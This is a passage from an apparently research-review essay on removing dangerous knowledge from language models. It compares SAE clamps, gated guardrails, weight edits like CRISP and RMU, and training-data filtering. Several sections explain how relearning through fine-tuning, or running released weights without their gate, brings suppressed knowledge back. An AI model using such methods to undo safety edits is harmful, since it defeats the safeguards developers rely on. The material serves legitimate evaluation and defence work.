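An edit that combines features with fine-tuning is the hardest to audit from labels, because the weights can change in ways that no label describes. A developer would have to test such a model much like one edited with RMU.

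If SAEs are used less for control, reviewers give up the option of approving an edit by reading its feature labels. They could still use an SAE to decide where to look for side effects of an edit made by another method, but they could not use it to show that they had found all of them.

### An experiment on the value of labels

The most direct test would have auditors forecast the results of edits they haven't seen. Researchers would prepare several dozen edits and a hundred sets of questions, covering the target subjects, closely related subjects and unrelated ones. They would secretly add a feature with a known side effect to some of the edits, and pair every edit with a random one of the same size as a control.

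Three groups of auditors would predict how each score changes:

- The first group sees the edited features with their real labels.
- The second sees the same features with labels shuffled between edits.
- The third sees only the stated purpose of the edit and the texts used to make it.

The third group is the most important comparison, because anyone can guess that an edit meant to remove virology knowledge will lower virology scores. If the first group predicted side effects better than the other two and found more of the planted features, auditors could learn about an edit from its labels. If the first group did no better than the third, auditors would learn as much from the developer's description.

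## Whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed

Even a complete record of an edit's effects would not show whether the target knowledge is gone. Someone who reports that a model has unlearned virology could be making any of three claims:

- The model no longer gives the answer.
- The edit suppresses the model's internal representation of the subject.
- The weights no longer hold the knowledge.

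Changes to a model's answers, its internal representations and its weights each need separate evidence. When Farrell and colleagues set feature 9163 to zero, they suppressed part of the model's representation of natural selection, but the model still answered the bat question correctly. A model that replies "I don't know" does not give the answer, but its representation of the subject may be intact. Clamping a feature can suppress a representation every time the model runs without changing any weights.

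*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes between removing data's influence from a model's parameters and suppressing information in its outputs. It warns that treating them as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

### What each kind of edit can support

| Kind of edit | The model no longer gives the answer | The edit suppresses the representation | The weights no longer hold the knowledge |
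|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping while the model runs | Yes, if tests confirm it | Partly, at the edited layer | No |
| Gated intervention | Yes, when the gate recognises the subject | Only if it edits activations and doesn't just replace the answer | No |
| Persistent edit | Yes, if tests confirm it | Partly, at the layers it targets | Possibly, but this needs separate evidence |

The middle column says "partly" because information about the subject can remain in other features or in the reconstruction error.

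The researchers who developed these methods mostly accept these limits. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their clamp leaves the knowledge in the weights. Hatua and colleagues note that their edit works only while the SAE is part of the running model, and say that such edits should not be "presented as certified deletion". Zehavi and colleagues say much the same about SCALPEL.

CRISP changes the model's weights, but Ashuach and colleagues do not formally guarantee that it removes the knowledge completely. They say some information may persist in distributed representations, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work. CRISP is therefore persistent in the sense that its edit stays in the model, even though some of the knowledge may stay too.

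Researchers have often recovered knowledge that models were supposed to have unlearned. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that methods based on fine-tuning or simple parameter changes typically mask capabilities rather than eliminate them.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

The strictest definition of removal compares the edited model with one that never had the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, start from a training set D and a precisely specified part of it, F, that the model should forget. Unlearning succeeds if

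Dist(edited model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

Dist measures how far apart the two are in weights or behaviour, and τ is the tolerance. Because training involves chance, the definition compares the range of models each procedure could produce rather than two individual models.

By this standard, a lower score on the forget questions isn't always better. A retrained model might still answer some of them correctly from general knowledge, in which case a model that refuses every question would differ from it. This is why ARIA could answer none of the cybersecurity questions correctly and still, on TOFU, look almost nothing like a model that had never seen the forgotten authors.

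The WMDP benchmark doesn't specify which training texts a model should forget, so Yoon and colleagues classify it as a test of capability suppression. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting specified data. Using the term this strictly would prevent some overclaiming, but a safety team may not care which texts a model learned about viruses from. The team's goal depends on a policy about what the model should help with, and Yoon and colleagues accept that such goals matter in practice.

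Researchers can also rarely make the comparison. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls retraining a modern language model from scratch computationally infeasible, so researchers rely on indirect measures. TOFU is an exception because it takes little compute to fine-tune another copy of the model on data that omits the invented authors the original is supposed to forget.

### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

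Multiple-choice accuracy is the most common indirect measure, and it can exaggerate forgetting. A model that refuses, produces gibberish or leaves its answers empty gets a low score even if it retains the knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviews twelve unlearning methods and finds that this measure often overstates their success because it doesn't assess the text the model generates.

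A test of written answers can mislead too, because a model may recognise an answer that it no longer produces. Suslik and colleagues asked their questions in both written and multiple-choice form. After CRISP, Llama chose the right option 36.9% of the time but wrote the right answer only 4.8% of the time. Guessing explains part of the gap. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, it recognised about 16% of them, still over three times as many as it wrote. After RMU, the scores were 22.8% and 4.2%. The multiple-choice score is no better than guessing, so these results give no sign of hidden knowledge.

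Even on the same multiple-choice questions, the result depends on how researchers read the answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared two ways. One takes the letter from A to D that the model considers most probable. The other shows the model only the question and scores the text a of each option by

(1/|a|) ln P(a | question)

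where |a| is the option's length. In an adversarial test on WMDP biology, an unlearned model scored 53.9% by letter, but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues checked the answers that it wrote. The first figure suggests that the model kept much of its knowledge, while the second makes the unlearning look far more successful.

The format can also change which method looks better. Feng and colleagues tested models edited with RMU and with NPO, which fine-tunes a model against the answers it should forget. They measured how easily a prompt could get correct answers out of each model. Both methods made this slightly harder when the models only had to choose a letter. When the models had to write the answer, RMU made correct answers harder to get, but NPO made them easier to get than in the original model. Feng and colleagues recommend testing every unlearned model in several formats, including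 the ones its users will need.

### What a relearning test measures

In a relearning test, researchers train the edited model further and then repeat the questions about the forgotten subject. If accuracy rises quickly, they usually conclude that the knowledge was still there and the training made it accessible again.

But the training may also teach the model something new. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a small model that couldn't have known the invented authors in TOFU because it was released before the dataset existed. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about the others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had no hidden knowledge to recover. They attribute the rise to accidental patterns shared by the two sets of questions.

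A relearning test needs a control, preferably a model that never learned the subject. Suppose an edited model's score rises from 30% to 65% after the extra training, and a control model's score rises from 30% to 60% after the same training. Only five of the edited model's 35 points then suggest leftover knowledge. If the control reached only 35%, the edited model's result would be strong evidence that the knowledge had survived.

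Prompts can carry information as well. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. This shows only that a long test prompt could contain the answers. A tester who used only a handful of the questions to prepare the prompt would have no obvious source for the other answers. Feng and colleagues propose that testers limit and report how much information their tests add.

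A failed attempt at relearning is also weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, since different training might have succeeded. Pal found that vulnerability to further training depends substantially on whether that training covers the forgotten subject or something else.

For gated methods, relearning tests measure whether the detector still works after further training, not whether the weights have lost the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained their models further after applying ARIA, and accuracy on the cybersecurity questions stayed at or below 0.25%. The gate must still have been attached, because the same models score about 32% without it. The detector therefore kept working after the weights changed. Muhamed and colleagues give the same explanation for why their guardrails resist relearning. They found that fine-tuning barely changes a model's activations, so the features that trigger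 the clamp still activate on the subject.

### Sparse autoencoder edits and fine-tuning side by side

Suslik and colleagues' 2026 study of 18 concepts is the most direct comparison of persistent edits. They trained each edited model on a small set of paragraphs about the erased concept, then asked the test questions again. After this training, Llama models edited with earlier methods answered between 70% and 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 84.4% for the original model. Their lead over guessing was therefore back to roughly 76% to 86% of the original model's lead.

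Before the extra training, two of these methods, CRISP and RMU, were 14 points apart in Llama. Afterwards, all the earlier methods were within six points of each other. This suggests that the two approaches share a limit and that choosing the target with SAE features doesn't remove it. But without a control model, we can't tell how much of the regained accuracy came from old knowledge and how much from the new paragraphs.

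Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a better result for PISCES, which uses SAE features to edit weights directly. After relearning from texts that excluded the answers to the test questions, Gemma's accuracy returned to 51.5% with PISCES and 85.4% with the method that had come closest to it at forgetting. Llama's accuracy returned to 65.4% with PISCES. So SAE edits don't seem to do worse than fine-tuning here, and a precise edit to the weights may do better. But the PISCES-edited models also regained much of the target knowledge.

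Suslik and colleagues think part of the problem is where these methods edit. RMU, CRISP and PISCES all leave the token embeddings unchanged, so a token from a name such as "Hogwarts" still brings information about Harry Potter into the model. Adding EMBER, which edits embeddings, to RMU and CRISP lowered accuracy after relearning by 31% to 33% in Llama and 16% to 24% in Gemma. The researchers' full method, which edits both embeddings and MLP layers without an SAE, held Llama's accuracy after relearning to 35%.

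This is good evidence that embeddings matter for robustness, but weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because altering the embeddings of the concept's main words may also make it harder to train the model on new text about the concept.

### Testing the representation itself

SAEs can also help researchers look for suppressed knowledge. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 ways of making an image classifier forget one class, such as birds. They found SAE features specific to that class and compared their values in the original model (h_orig) and the unlearned one (h_unl). They then set each feature to

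h_unl + 10 (h_orig − h_unl)

and let the remaining layers finish. If the model recognised birds again, Jang and colleagues concluded that the method had only suppressed the class. On one of the two image sets, eight of the 12 methods returned to over 80% accuracy when edited at layer 10. A method that resets layers stayed at 0%.

This test may also add some of the information it is meant to detect. If a feature has a value of 5 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned one, the edit sets it to 41, far above anything in the original. Because the added information comes from the original model, a high score shows that the later layers can still use bird features, but not that the unlearned model still produces them. The study covers only image classifiers, and Jang and colleagues leave language models for future work.

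In one of the 12 methods, the pretrained model was trained again on the new data with all birds left out. The resulting model's accuracy on birds still rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6% in the test. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general visual features from pretraining, which the later training had not removed.

### Filtering the training data

If the knowledge comes from pretraining, a developer can remove the dangerous texts before pretraining begins, an approach that *Deep Ignorance* studies. Of the options here, this most directly supports the claim that the knowledge is absent from the weights, since a model can't have learned from texts it never saw. Jang and colleagues say that retraining from scratch on only the retained data guarantees complete removal but is often too expensive. The extra cost is much smaller for a model that hasn't been trained yet, because the developer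 has to pay for training anyway.

The guarantee covers only the influence of the removed texts, so a model may still know the subject. The filter may miss some documents, and the remaining ones may state the same facts. A model may also work out a dangerous method from harmless knowledge. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model rebuilding a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They regard this as a fundamental limit on unlearning, and it applies equally to filtering.

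Filtering, like feature selection, requires separating dangerous biology from harmless biology, and filtering mistakes are harder to correct after training. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise them, so removing that knowledge could weaken the model's own safeguards.

An SAE edit takes much less compute than training a filtered model, and it can address a danger that nobody anticipated before training. A developer can combine the two, filtering out the subjects they can identify in advance and using later edits for the rest. A filtered model would also make a good control for relearning tests.

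### Hosted models and released weights

*SoK* (2025), another survey, calls suppression a more pragmatic alternative because irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Whether suppression is enough depends largely on who has the model's weights.

When a company serves a model only through an interface, suppressing knowledge can be enough to prevent misuse, provided that it works on the requests people actually make. Farrell and colleagues suggest this use for their own method. Unlike removal, suppression could be lifted for vetted users, such as cybersecurity professionals, who Barez and colleagues note need details that would be dangerous in other hands. But the protection would end if someone stole the weights.

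Hiding an answer may not satisfy a deletion request. The right to erasure in EU data protection law covers personal data, and a company that only blocks questions about someone still has whatever its model learned about them. Barez and colleagues observe that the law treats deletion as all or nothing, while existing tests can give only probabilistic evidence that a model has lost the information.

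Barez and colleagues count hosted models that customers can fine-tune among those at risk from relearning. The tests of ARIA and the guardrails are most useful for these models, because the customer changes the weights while the company continues to run the gate. The tests suggest that a gate can keep working after fine-tuning, although ARIA's developers tested only two small models and reported no results for other methods under the same conditions.

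Once a developer releases the weights, people can run the model without its clamp or gate. Only filtering and persistent edits still have an effect, and an edit has to withstand any further training people do. Accuracy returns to 70% or more after a little training, so CRISP and RMU are not strong enough to justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without them.
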